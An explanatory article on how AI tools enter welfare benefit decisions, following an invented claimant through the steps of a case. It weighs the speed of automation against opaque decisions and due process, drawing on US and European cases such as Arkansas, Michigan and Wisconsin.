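# AI in welfare administration: efficiency gains, opaque decisions and human oversight

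## How AI enters benefit decisions and what it can hide

Welfare administration is the work of deciding who qualifies for public benefits, paying those benefits, checking the payments afterwards and settling disputes. It covers unemployment, disability and child benefits, food and housing assistance, and public health insurance for people on low incomes. It also overlaps with related casework, such as screening reports of child abuse. Agencies have used computers for this work since the 1960s. More recently they have added tools labelled artificial intelligence (AI), a term that officials and researchers apply to anything from a scripted eligibility check to a chatbot. These tools appeal to agencies because they have too few staff for the enormous numbers of similar cases they handle, and software can cut delay and cost. The worry is that the tools can make decisions opaque, meaning that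 the people affected by them or responsible for them cannot find out how the agency reached them.

Welfare agencies usually use AI at particular steps of a benefit case rather than to decide the whole case at once. What it hides depends on the step and the kind of tool.

### One claim, from application to appeal

Ruth Okell, an invented claimant, cooks in a school canteen, has two children and rents a flat. Her hours change from week to week, and she applies for a monthly supplement that depends on household earnings. The real tools that could be used in her case come from several countries and programmes, and no single agency necessarily has them all.

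The applicant starts with an online form. A chatbot may answer her questions about it. KFF, a US health policy research group, reports that some state programmes of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, now offer one. When she photographs her payslips, software may check that the picture is legible. Pennsylvania has a tool that does this, according to Code for America, a nonprofit that works on government technology. Some benefits require almost no application. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes how registering a birth in the Netherlands triggers a pre-filled claim for child benefit, which the parents need only verify.

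Next, the agency checks what Ruth has entered. Software can read the figures on her payslips and compare them with tax or payroll records. Michigan's food assistance agency has used text recognition for several years and recently added "AI-assisted case reading" that flags discrepancies, according to Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). A spokesperson said that staff remain responsible for every decision. In Ruth's case, a discrepancy might arise only because the payroll record covers four weeks while the form asks about a calendar month.

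The next step is the eligibility decision. A program applies the income limit and other conditions, calculates an amount, and either issues the decision or proposes one to a caseworker, a public employee who assesses, decides or reviews individual cases. Zouridis and colleagues report that in 2014 the computer issued 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions without a caseworker. Payment follows, and it can also change without anyone looking at the file. For example, the Dutch entitlement changes when a child turns 6 or 12, and the parents receive the underlying decision only if they ask for it.

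Some months later the agency picks a share of its cases for review. A statistical model may rank them, as the UK's model does with requests for benefit advances, and Ruth's uneven earnings could move her up the list. If the reviewer concludes that the agency overpaid her, the agency will want the money back. The Dutch agency that collects traffic fines uses data analysis to separate promising claims from hopeless ones before it spends money on debt collectors, and a benefits agency could use the same method for overpayments.

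Ruth can object or appeal. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) report in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that in the Dutch student grant system of the late 1980s, no person assessed an application until the applicant formally objected. By then, a misread payslip may have led to a wrong income figure and a wrong payment, which later becomes a debt. The error can also reach another agency. The Dutch child benefit decision, for example, goes straight to another body, whose computers use it to prepare a claim for a means-tested supplement.

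### Coded rules, risk scores and language models

In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) criticize research on government AI for often treating very different systems as the same. They propose five classes, based on what each lets officials, auditors and citizens do. Three broader kinds are enough to follow a benefit case.

Coded rules are instructions that people write and a computer applies in the same way to every case. They take structured facts, such as income, ages and address, and produce a yes or no, an amount or a letter. This category includes software robots, which are scripts that use existing programs as a clerk would, opening a record and copying a figure into another screen. The OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security* describes an example from Catalonia, where a 2015 law obliges energy companies to maintain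 a basic supply for poor households that cannot pay. Each month the company sends the municipality a list of customers in arrears. Civil servants upload it, and the system fetches data on each household, checks the conditions and fills in a report for the company. The same inputs always give the same result, so in principle a household can follow the logic and challenge it. But staff see a completed report, the household sees requests for consent and an outcome, and the OECD found that public awareness of the automated step was limited.

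Fixed rules can still be wrong. Rystrøm and colleagues point to the eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California, whose failures typically came from rules that programmers had coded incorrectly or from software that distorted the policy. A rule can also do harm when it works exactly as written. In their hypothetical example, a rule that refuses anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment may shut out women on maternity leave.

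A risk score is a number that a statistical model, trained on past cases, gives a claim or family to rank it for attention. The inputs are facts about the case, and the weights on those facts come from old cases whose outcome the agency already knows. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted factors and converts the sum into a probability:

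p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a fact about the family, and each b is the weight the model has learned for it. Auditors can read the weights to see which facts raise the score. This makes the model interpretable, meaning it is simple enough for a person to follow how its inputs produce its output. A random forest combines the results of many decision trees, and a neural network passes its inputs through layers of weights that mean little individually, so neither gives auditors a comparable list of weights. They have to test these models from outside, by feeding them cases and comparing the results, or rely on an after-the-fact explanation, which a second method produces and which may not match what the model did.

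With either sort of model, a caseworker may see Ruth's score, or only that her case is in the review queue. Ruth may see nothing except a letter asking for more documents. The score is based on how similar cases turned out in the past. It does not prove that she has broken any rule, and the law on eligibility plays no direct part in it.

Language models are AI systems trained on text that can process text, scans or recordings to answer questions, summarise and draft. Many current document tools are narrower, built from text recognition, speech recognition and sorting software, but they are used at the same stage of a case. Kela, Finland's social security institution, used such a platform to process more than 16 million attachments in 2024. The platform also sorts messages and transcribes phone calls where staff switch that function on, but it does not make benefit decisions.

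How much a caseworker can check depends a good deal on what the screen shows. Germany's Federal Employment Agency has a tool for job adverts (not for claims) that shows the original advert beside the fields the software has filled in, with a confidence score for each. Staff accept, change or reject the entries. If Ruth's payslip had been shown this way, a misread figure would at least have appeared next to the true one. A summary of her file or a transcript of her interview is harder to check unless the caseworker can easily open the source.

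Mistakes can be even harder to spot when AI answers policy questions. *AI Powered SNAP Modernization* (2025), from the American Public Human Services Association (APHSA), which represents state and local agencies, describes focus groups on a chatbot that would answer questions about food assistance for staff or claimants. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built to guide business owners through local rules, wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. A caseworker who asked a similar tool whether a claimant's overtime counts as income would get a fluent answer, and any mistake might not be apparent from the wording. Asking the model for its reasons does not settle whether the answer is right because, as Rystrøm and colleagues stress, the explanation it produces may not reflect the real basis of the output.

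The same paper separately discusses agents, which are language models that can use other software to carry out a sequence of steps on their own. It describes their use in public administration as still in its infancy. Its early example is Bürokratt, an Estonian government chatbot whose upgrade is meant to let it query several agencies' data on a citizen's behalf.

### Where opaqueness comes from

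Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical expertise, and the complexity of learned models. The distinction is useful because each source calls for a different remedy.

Secrecy is a choice that an agency or vendor could reverse. An agency may withhold its risk factors because it fears that cheats will learn to avoid them. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* notes that AI developers do not have to explain how their products work and that many call the information proprietary. An agency may also keep its documentation internal, as the German agency did when it documented its job-advert tool's data sources and performance on its intranet. None of the institutions that the OECD studied in Catalonia, Germany and Finland kept a public register of its AI systems.

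Lack of expertise is a different problem, and publishing the code would not solve it. Arkansas used an algorithm to set the hours of home care that Medicaid would cover, and thousands of residents lost hours. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state, told Axios that Arkansas had nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked until more than a year and a half into using it. De Liban eventually worked it out alone, which suggests that a determined outsider could understand the algorithm and that the state had never acquired the knowledge.

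Complexity remains a problem even when the agency is open and its staff are skilled. In a large learned model, the effect of Ruth's irregular hours may be spread across thousands of weights and depend on everything else in her file, so no one can point to a rule.

Coded rules can also be opaque. Zouridis and colleagues found the rules behind the Dutch child benefit and income tax systems "virtually untraceable". Even the IT experts could not isolate them from the administrative process, because the systems were old, programmers had added to them for years, and some of the logic sat inside the online forms. These systems did not use machine learning, so the case fits Burrell's scheme only awkwardly. It suggests that age and poor record-keeping can make a decision about as hard to trace as a neural network can.

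### From caseworkers to system designers

Opacity also has an organisational side. In 2002 Bovens and Zouridis described a change in large agencies that make routine legal decisions. They started with the "street-level bureaucrat", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for a public employee who deals with citizens face to face and has real latitude in deciding what they get. Such officials once decided Dutch student grants. They often knew the students, sometimes rang to ask how they were doing, and could award a girl less than a boy on the grounds that she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education.

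Computers came into use in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. But automating one step forces an agency to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposed decision. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in forms and the computer issued the decisions. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. In the system-level bureaucracy that follows, citizens enter their own data, and the remaining employees design and maintain the system, manage the process, or handle questions and objections.

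When benefit decisions are automated, discretion, the freedom to choose how a rule applies, passes to the system's designers. They must decide what a vague statutory term means in code, which database supplies the income figure and what happens when a field is empty. The designers of the student grant system had to turn the provisions on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their reading. When a designer misreads the law, the error is repeated in every case the rule covers, while an official's misreading affects only some cases.

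Software cannot be influenced by seeing a claimant arrive by car, as an official might be. The 2020 update credits automation with faster and more equal treatment, but warns that it makes hard cases harder to accommodate. It also identifies a newer group with wide discretion, the data analysts who look for patterns and suggest which cases to check. Ministers and senior managers still have formal authority over all these groups, but the update judges political control to be quite limited, based on a Dutch parliamentary inquiry into government IT.

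Some researchers dispute parts of this picture. Zouridis and colleagues themselves cite Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), who found that staff in such agencies kept room for interpretation and that automation had merely hidden it. *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* (Zajko, 2023) objects more broadly that suspicion of claimants and opaque decisions are much older than machine learning, and that attention to AI can distract from them. The case of the student with the car lends some support to this, since the student would have had as much trouble finding out the reason for the refusal as Ruth would have with a risk score. Automation changes the scale and the number of people one has to ask before finding somebody who knows.

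### Oversight before, during and after a decision

Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, question, change or stop what an automated system does, before or after a decision takes effect. The term covers quite different arrangements, and officials who give assurances that "a human is involved" rarely make clear which one they mean.

A person can check each decision before it takes effect. This practice is older than AI. Dutch municipal social services used to send caseworkers' decisions to a legal colleague for review before issuing them. Michigan describes a similar check when it says that staff make all case decisions. The check protects Ruth only if the caseworker has the time and information to disagree with the software. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong, makes such disagreement less likely.

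Monitoring the system as a whole can reveal errors that caseworkers are not well placed to see. If a faulty rule lowers awards by a few per cent across a state, each file looks ordinary and the error is visible only in the totals. Amanda Renteria, who heads Code for America, told Axios that states should try a tool in small counties first and watch for sharp drops in eligibility, which could mean that it needs correction. For AI agents, Rystrøm and colleagues argue that evaluation after the event is too late and that officials need to be able to intervene while the system is running.

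Correction comes afterwards, through objections, appeals and repayments, and it depends on someone, often the claimant, noticing the error. The software can also limit what staff can correct. In the Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues examined, staff who withdrew a decision sometimes could not delete the code that recorded it and could only attach a note marking it as inaccurate. In a system like that, the old code might stay in Ruth's file even if she won her appeal.

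### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a correct claim or harmless case that the system flags as wrong or risky. Suppose Ruth reported her wages accurately, but the model flagged a jump in her income because two paydays fell in one month. The harm to her depends on what the agency does next. It might only call her to check, but if it stops her payment, she may be unable to pay her rent. A false negative is a wrong claim or risky case that the system fails to flag. If Ruth had forgotten to report a pay rise and the model had not flagged her claim, the overpayment would have kept growing until someone found it.

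Some invented figures show how reducing false negatives can increase false positives. Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims contain an error, and a model flags 1,000 claims and catches 300 of the 500. That leaves 200 false negatives and 700 false positives, so seven in ten of the people under review have done nothing wrong. If the agency lowers the threshold so that the model flags 2,000 claims and catches 400 errors, false negatives fall to 100 but false positives rise to 1,600. The agency has reviewed 900 more correct claims to find 100 more wrong ones. No formula can set the right balance, because it depends on how one weighs public money against the trouble caused to people like Ruth.

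These terms apply to flags, but many errors can occur without one. If a coded rule miscalculates Ruth's income, she gets the wrong amount. The payment error rate includes such mistakes. It is the share of benefit spending paid wrongly, counting both overpayments and underpayments, so paying Ruth 40 too little and her neighbour 40 too much adds 80 to the total error. The rate does not measure fraud, although people often use it that way in political arguments.

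### How widely agencies use these tools in 2026

The United States has the most recent figures, largely because of H.R. 1, a federal law of July 2025. It will make states bear part of the cost of benefits under SNAP, the national food assistance programme, and has prompted them to work on reducing their payment error rates. In May and June 2026 the Urban Institute and APHSA surveyed state SNAP agencies, and 39 of the 50 replied. APHSA's *State Strategies to Improve SNAP Payment Accuracy* reports that 82% were using or considering AI or automation to reduce errors. That figure is imprecise because it includes ordinary automation and states that were only considering these tools. A firmer finding is that 16 states already had tools that flag high-risk cases for extra review, and another 15 were considering them. Of the 38 states that answered a question on data, 21 were using predictive analytics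 to find such cases.

Medicaid agencies seem to be moving more slowly. From January 2027, the same law requires 43 states (including the District of Columbia) to check that many adult enrollees are working or exempt. Tolbert, Diana and colleagues (2026) surveyed those states between January and March 2026 for *An Early Look at Policy Decisions*. Six planned to use AI for the checks, and 21 had not decided. Five of the six wanted it to process documents and match data, and three planned to have it deal directly with clients. *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* (Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "small but growing number" of states use AI for Medicaid enrolment in general.

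European figures are older and rougher. OECD (2025) cites an observatory of public sector technology that, by May 2025, had identified 58 uses of AI in social protection by national governments in the European Union, 17 by regional governments and 40 by local ones. The count misses any uses that agencies have not disclosed. The OECD found that its member countries used AI in social programmes mostly for client support, back-office work and fraud detection, and that using it to predict who might need early help was still uncommon. Some US politicians want to use AI closer to the decision itself. Axios reported in June 2026 that Florida's lawmakers had put money in the state's 2027 budget for an AI system to check whether people are eligible for food assistance.

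## Three positions on speed and explanation

AI is spreading through agencies that already struggle to pay people on time, and scholars disagree about how to weigh speed against explanation. Some hold that delay and inconsistency harm claimants so much that faster, more uniform software is worth having even if its workings are hard to explain. Others reply that the state owes reasons to anyone who depends on a benefit, so an unexplained decision is defective even when it is correct. A smaller group argues that good design and testing can make decisions both fast and explainable. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, describes managerial and critical writing on welfare algorithms as two traditions that almost never overlap.

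### The harm in slow and uneven decisions

The argument for automation begins with the performance of offices that rely on caseworkers. Early in the pandemic, US states received between 11 and 33 times as many regular unemployment claims as in the preceding three months. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that states made roughly 90% of first payments within three weeks before the pandemic. That share fell to nearly 50% and did not rise above 80% again until 2023. For much of 2020, over a third of applicants waited more than a month for their benefit. At the start, around 250,000 people, about one in ten, waited more than 70 days, long enough for a tenant like Ruth to have missed two rent payments.

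Hiring did not close the gap. Minnesota officials calculated that they would need about 4,000 staff, up from 1,500, and called that increase impractical. New adjudicators typically train for six to eight weeks and take far longer to feel competent. In California, some tasks took two to five times as long after a round of hiring, partly because experienced staff had to teach the new hires.

Mistakes were common even before the surge. Federal auditors sample each state's unemployment decisions every quarter and mark them on how well staff gathered the facts, applied the law and explained the result. A state meets the standard if 75% of the sample passes. Between 2010 and 2019, states met it 52% of the time. Mistakes were also common in food assistance, where agencies made 34% of SNAP denials improperly in 2019 and 45% in 2023.

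The 45% figure combines wrong decisions with procedural failures such as inadequate notice, so some of those households were probably ineligible. It also does not measure unaided human judgement, because caseworkers at these agencies often use software from the 1970s and 1980s, and a bad notice may come from the program that prints it. Still, a claimant at a conventional office today cannot count on a decision that is both correct and properly explained.

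Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that government already runs on algorithms, because people's brains and official procedures both follow steps that outsiders cannot see. These human algorithms are prone to fatigue, prejudice and groupthink, so the sensible question, in their view, is whether human or digital algorithms work better at a given task. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, give an example from welfare: officials who process US disability claims reach markedly different results. An applicant who draws a strict adjudicator may get a clear refusal letter that doesn't reveal that another adjudicator would have approved the claim. A single program would at least treat identical claims alike, and correcting an error in it might also be easier than retraining many adjudicators.

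The obvious objection is that nobody may be able to say why the program refused a claim. Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, answer it by separating two things that people mean by transparency. Fishbowl transparency lets the public look at what government holds and does, which could include source code. Reasoned transparency requires government to explain its actions. US law demands neither in full, they argue. An agency could meet its duty to give reasons by stating what its model predicts and what goal it optimises, and then disclosing three further things:

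- the data it holds on the claimant, so that she can check them;
- how often the model errs on a set of test cases;
- the results of checks that the software ran correctly in her case.

They compare the model to a thermometer. An inspector who penalises a business for storing food too warm has to show a court only that the thermometer is accurate and that the inspector used it properly. Courts also do not try to uncover every cause of a decision in an official's mind.

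Some political scientists make a related case about what governments can do. In *Rethink government with AI*, Margetts and Dorobantu (2019) urge policymakers to use data to make services responsive, efficient and fair. In *How to build progressive public services with data science and artificial intelligence*, Margetts, Dorobantu and Bright (2024) apply the idea to British services that have to improve without major increases in spending. In *Rethinking AI for Good Governance*, Margetts (2022) points out that data and modelling have made some long-standing biases explicit for the first time. Officials in old bureaucracies could look up one case in the files but could not analyse thousands together. But Margetts is more cautious than Coglianese about individual decisions, calling risk scores for individuals much more controversial than forecasts of total demand. Margetts also accepts that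 people rightly expect to understand a decision on their benefits, even if they do not expect the same of a search engine.

The evidence that software decides better comes mostly from outside welfare. Coglianese and Lai cite research suggesting that algorithms could cut jailing at the bail stage by up to 42% with no change in crime, and could raise the number of water polluters that regulators identify by as much as 600%. In both fields, researchers can check predictions against later events or inspectors' findings. Disability decisions are harder to check because the main record of who was entitled is the past decisions of those same inconsistent adjudicators. A model trained on those decisions would learn something like their average, which would make outcomes more uniform but would not show that they were right. Coglianese and Lai allow for this problem by advising against automation where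 an agency cannot define its goal precisely or lacks suitable data.

### The right to reasons

The classic legal argument for giving reasons comes from the US Supreme Court in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City had been holding full hearings only after it stopped people's welfare payments. The Court treated a benefit to which a person is legally entitled as something like property, and Justice Brennan wrote that public assistance was "not mere charity". Before ending it, the agency had to tell the recipient why, let the recipient answer the evidence in person, and have an impartial official decide and state reasons. The Court knew that the city would pay some ineligible people while they waited for a hearing, but thought this better than leaving an eligible family with nothing to live on.

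The reasoning in the case also applies to a decision that is correct but unexplained, although the case did not involve one. Suppose the agency correctly stops Ruth's supplement because her hours went up in March, but its letter says only that her household no longer meets the conditions. Ruth cannot tell whether the agency counted her wages properly or mistook a month with two paydays for a rise, so she has no basis for deciding whether to appeal. She also does not know whether the supplement would come back if her hours fell. A right of appeal is of little use without this information, and people with good grounds may give up as readily as people with none.

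In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) applied this argument to software. Citron argues that automated systems often fail to give meaningful notice, and that hearings lose much of their value because hearing officers tend to presume the computer is right. Citron also objects on democratic grounds. Agencies are supposed to let the public take part in making rules, but programmers inevitably alter the rules when they turn them into code, and voters, legislators and courts can't properly review the changes.

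A case from Arkansas shows how a stated reason can help people spot mistakes. The state's home care algorithm, which its own staff took more than a year and a half to explain, replaced visits by nurses. Calo and Citron report in *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) that the system reduced an amputee's care because he had "no foot problems". Anyone who reads that reason can see the mistake, but the reduced number of hours alone would not have revealed it.

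Other critics focus more on power than on procedure. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks uses "digital poorhouse" to describe the automated screening, risk scores and shared databases that together keep poor people under watch. One of her cases is Indiana, which refused people benefits for "failure to cooperate" without telling them which document was missing or faulty. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, warned in a 2019 report on the digital welfare state that citizens were becoming ever more visible to their governments, but not the other way around. Both writers see opaque decisions as part of an unequal relationship in which claimants have to disclose everything to an agency that discloses very little.

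Dedyaev suggests making that complaint more precise by asking who bears the cost of a false positive. Under *Goldberg* the state does, because it has to keep paying the benefit during the dispute, but if an agency stops payment as soon as a model flags a claim, the cost falls on the claimant. Dedyaev argues that systems tend to drift towards the second arrangement, because a budget office can count fraud detected and money saved but has no figure for hardship avoided. The drift is also hard to undo. Michigan's unemployment agency took one administrative decision to switch on a fraud detection system that falsely accused tens of thousands of people, and reversing course took nine years and a $20 million settlement.

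Some reformers therefore want to keep people at the centre of the decision. The *Phase One Report* (2025) of the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits says the US Social Security Administration should prioritise human decision-making in disability cases and not use AI in ways that impede applicants' rights. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) consider two claims far too optimistic for decisions about human beings: that people decide so badly that machines must be an improvement, and that machines will improve human decisions by assisting with them.

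Coglianese and Lai could fairly answer that people send useless notices too, and the SNAP figures support them. But an agency that fails to explain its decisions still has a duty to do so. Delay is a harder problem for the critics. A family that waits 70 days for its first payment has no decision to contest, and *Goldberg*, which protects people against losing a benefit, does little for those still waiting for one. If giving every claimant full reasons made the queue longer, some of the harm would fall on the people at the back of it.

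### Testing as a form of due process

Ho and colleagues, one of whom led work on modernising unemployment insurance at the US Department of Labor, think that agencies face a false choice between a broken status quo and reckless automation. Their examples are Michigan and Missouri. Michigan's automated fraud detection system accused nearly 40,000 unemployment applicants, and 93% of the accusations were wrong. Missouri's food assistance agency kept relying on its overstretched staff instead of automating. It refused people for not having had an interview that it required but made practically impossible to schedule. Claimants sued both agencies for denying them due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Neither agency had kept adequate track of what was happening to claimants.

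The lawsuits also persuaded Ho and colleagues that individual challenges are not enough on their own. In the federal case against Michigan, the judges refused to let all the victims sue together because their circumstances varied, and only four plaintiffs carried on. The case came to focus on the wording of notices, so the court had little reason to ask how the agency could have designed a better system or supervised its contractors. In Missouri, by contrast, a judge ordered continuing reports on the agency's performance. Ho and colleagues draw on the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who argued in the 1970s that due process should include managing quality across all cases, since appeals by a few people do little to improve decisions for everyone else.

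They conclude from this that evaluation is a legal duty. They argue that an agency that adopts AI without measuring its errors probably violates due process, because it exposes claimants to an unknown risk of wrongly losing benefits. The agency also probably breaches the rule against arbitrary action, because it has ignored an important part of the problem. Federal purchasing rules support this conclusion by directing agencies to plan tests before buying major systems. No court has adopted a general duty to evaluate, so this remains an argument about how judges and officials should read existing law.

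Ho and colleagues propose more testing when the stakes are higher. Software that reads documents may need only an accuracy test and spot checks. A chatbot needs to be tested with realistic questions from different kinds of users, and the agency has to check how it changes staff's work. If software decides claims itself, they want bias tests, field experiments, continuing checks and regular human review. At every level they want a comparison with the existing service, so agencies must first find out how accurate their own staff are.

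Tax administration shows that this is possible. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) records calls to its helpline and reviews a random sample, and it reported that 91.4% of answers on tax law were accurate in 2023. No comparable public figure exists for the helplines or chatbots that serve unemployment and food assistance claimants. Testing can also go wrong, as it did in an older experiment in which the IRS gave its phone staff an "expert system", a program that told them which questions to ask. Preliminary results showed accuracy up by 21 percentage points, but government auditors found that nobody had checked whether staff had used the program properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused further funding until the IRS had tested the program better.

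Ho and colleagues also warn against drawing quick conclusions from simple totals. Suppose 10,000 people phone an agency each month, and another 5,000 have questions but never call because the lines are open only in working hours. A new chatbot might help those 5,000 without changing the number of calls, and an agency that looked only at call totals would conclude that the chatbot had failed.

In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin offers a different way to have both speed and explanation. She argues that agencies and companies should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards, because such explanations can misrepresent what the model did. She adds that on structured data with meaningful variables, a simple model can often be as accurate as a complex one.

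Ho and colleagues themselves raise a good objection to requiring tests. If agencies have to evaluate AI but never have to evaluate caseworkers, they may avoid useful software and keep failing people in the old way. Ho and colleagues would therefore exempt small pilots with a safe fallback, let agencies measure staff and software at the same time where no earlier figures exist, and rely more on monitoring during use than on paperwork before it.

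Their own figures suggest another objection that they do not fully answer: measurement will not protect claimants unless a bad result brings the agency a penalty or forces it to change course. The federal government already measures improper SNAP denials, and the rate rose from 34% to 45% in four years while states faced no penalty for it. In unemployment insurance, states that miss a standard write a corrective plan. They submitted 874 of these plans in 2022, some only a few sentences long.

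Testing also only partly answers Ruth's original complaint. She can learn from a low error rate that the agency is usually right, but not why her payment stopped. Ho and colleagues recognise dignity and transparency as values, and suggest surveys and focus groups to find out whether claimants feel that a service respects them. Citron and Eubanks would probably not accept a satisfaction score in place of an explanation.

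### The *Mathews* balance for an automated decision

The same legal test applies to all these arguments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that the government does not have to hold a hearing before it stops disability benefits, although *Goldberg* required one for welfare. It ruled this way partly because disability benefits do not depend on financial need and partly because the evidence is mostly medical documents. The Court weighed three things: the private interest at stake; the risk that the procedure will wrongly deprive someone of it, together with the probable value of extra safeguards; and the public interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

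Suppose that the agency paying Ruth's supplement lets software stop payments when payroll data suggest that a household earns too much. The software stops 2,000 payments a month, and claimants can appeal afterwards. (The figures here are invented.) Ruth's private interest is strong because the supplement goes to people with low earnings, so her case looks more like *Goldberg* than *Mathews*. The longer an appeal takes, the more harm a mistake does.

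The agency has to test how often it stops payments wrongly. Suppose a test finds that 8% of the 2,000 stops each month are mistakes, affecting 160 households. As an extra safeguard, a caseworker could phone each household before its payment stops. At half an hour per call, this would take 1,000 hours a month. If the calls caught three-quarters of the mistakes, they would protect 120 households, at a little over eight hours of staff time each. The public would also keep paying ineligible households while they waited for the call. Many people would think eight hours of staff time is reasonable to keep a family's rent paid.

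The answer changes with the error rate:

| Share of stops that are wrong | Wrongful stops a month | Mistakes the calls catch | Staff hours per household protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 15 | 67 |
| 8% | 160 | 120 | 8 |
| 20% | 400 | 300 | 3 |

An agency that has never tested its software does not know which row it is in. Ho and colleagues' main point about *Mathews* is that without such testing, a court has nothing to weigh under the second factor.

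Coglianese and Lehr expect automated decisions to pass the test without much difficulty, because good software should reduce errors and costs. Coglianese and Lai go further and suggest that due process might one day require algorithms. If caseworkers used to get 15% of these stops wrong, an error rate of 8% is an improvement. But the second factor also covers the value of additional safeguards, which both papers omit when they list the factors. Software that makes fewer mistakes than the old procedure could still fail the test if a cheap phone call would prevent most of the remaining ones.

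Citron's deeper objection is that courts apply the balance to one case at a time. Suppose it would take 5,000 hours to work out how the software reaches its results and correct it. That would be absurd for Ruth's one lost payment alone. But if the correction removed half the errors, it would spare 1,920 households a wrongful stop over two years, at less than three hours each. A judge who sees only Ruth's file has no occasion to count those households, even though the system repeats the error in every similar case.

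The balance also has no obvious place for an explanation that leaves the error rate unchanged. If the agency sent full reasons to all 2,000 households and no result changed, the letters would count only as a cost. Mashaw criticised the Court's approach for this reason, arguing that it focused too narrowly on accuracy to account for dignity, transparency or trust. People who believe claimants have a right to reasons must therefore argue either that reasons reduce errors, as in Arkansas, or that *Mathews* is an incomplete test.

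### Where they part

Much of the disagreement is about facts, including how large the gains are. Coglianese and Lai expect large savings in time and error, but little of their evidence comes from benefit offices. More closely related evidence includes Wisconsin's use of AI on its unemployment backlog and the audit of state chatbots by Ho and colleagues. If the gains are small, or go to the agency's budget rather than to claimants, the case for accepting opaque decisions is much weaker.

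A second dispute is whether accuracy requires complexity. Coglianese and Lehr assume that the best models will be hard to put into words and ask how the law can accommodate them. If Rudin is right about the kind of data welfare agencies hold, agencies could avoid this problem for many risk scores by choosing a model that staff can read.

It is also unclear how much secrecy agencies need. Coglianese and Lehr think the law allows agencies to withhold inspection criteria and contractors' trade secrets, but they also note that an agency could often avoid commercial secrecy by writing a different contract. Critics who object to hidden models may be objecting largely to agencies' purchasing decisions.

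Coglianese and Lai regard concerns about accountability as weaker when a person, such as a caseworker, makes the final decision, and the disability task force wants such a person in place. That reassurance depends on whether reviewers catch errors in practice. Coglianese and Lehr treat a decision that an official rubber-stamps as the algorithm's decision.

How soon systemic errors surface matters just as much. A uniform program may be easier to correct than hundreds of adjudicators, but only after someone notices the fault. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful debts against benefit recipients, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal both went on for years. Continuous testing should shorten that time if agencies look for the right errors and act on what they find.

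The positions also differ on what the law can secure. *Goldberg* entitles a recipient to notice and a hearing, Coglianese and Lehr would add data and error rates, and Ho and colleagues want a duty to evaluate. The Michigan litigation suggests a court may examine the notices closely but barely look at the system that triggered them.

Nearly all of this writing makes assumptions about what claimants would accept. Ruth might well prefer a correct payment this Friday to a carefully reasoned decision in ten weeks, but she might choose differently if she instead got a letter on Friday telling her that her payments had stopped.

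## How large are the gains, and who receives them?

How much explanation is worth giving up for speed depends on how much faster the software makes decisions. Agencies and vendors tend to report one impressive number, but their numbers measure different things. Some count cases handled, such as documents sorted or claims released. Others measure time to decision, from application to answer, or accuracy, meaning how often the answer is right under the law. Net cost is what the agency spends on the software and on checking and correcting its work, minus what it saves in staff time and wrong payments. A full account would also include the hours claimants spend on forms, phone queues and requests for proof, but agencies rarely count them.

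One of these can improve without the others improving. If software reads Ruth's renewal form in ten minutes but her file then waits a week for a caseworker, the agency has handled the form faster without benefiting her.

### Wisconsin's backlog

The best-known success story comes from Wisconsin's unemployment system. When the state cannot verify something that affects a claim, it places a "hold" that stops the claim until a staff member reviews the problem. One person can have several holds. The state's Department of Workforce Development received about 1.6 million weekly claims in 2019, then 14.1 million between mid-March 2020 and late November 2021. Ho and colleagues report that it took on more than 1,300 extra staff but still had a backlog of 770,000 claims.

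In October 2020 the department brought in Google and a subcontractor, SpringML, to build a model that predicts how a caseworker would resolve each hold. The model gives each prediction a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the department considered releasing a hold only if the score was above 0.7 or 0.8, depending on the type of prediction. Staff then released holds in batches. If the model did not support a release, the hold stayed in place for a person to review. The department says it denied nobody benefits because of the model. On 30 December it announced that the backlog was gone. A senior official later said the AI "made no mistakes" and had taught itself the state's eligibility rules from four million decided claims.

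The department's own records show a smaller backlog. The Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau, which examined the system in December 2021, reports that on 28 November 2020 the backlog consisted of 98,915 holds on the claims of 65,348 people. The larger figure may count weekly claims, since 65,348 people who each waited twelve weeks would have filed about 784,000 of them. The department also describes the training data differently, as 2.9 million resolved holds belonging to about 717,000 people.

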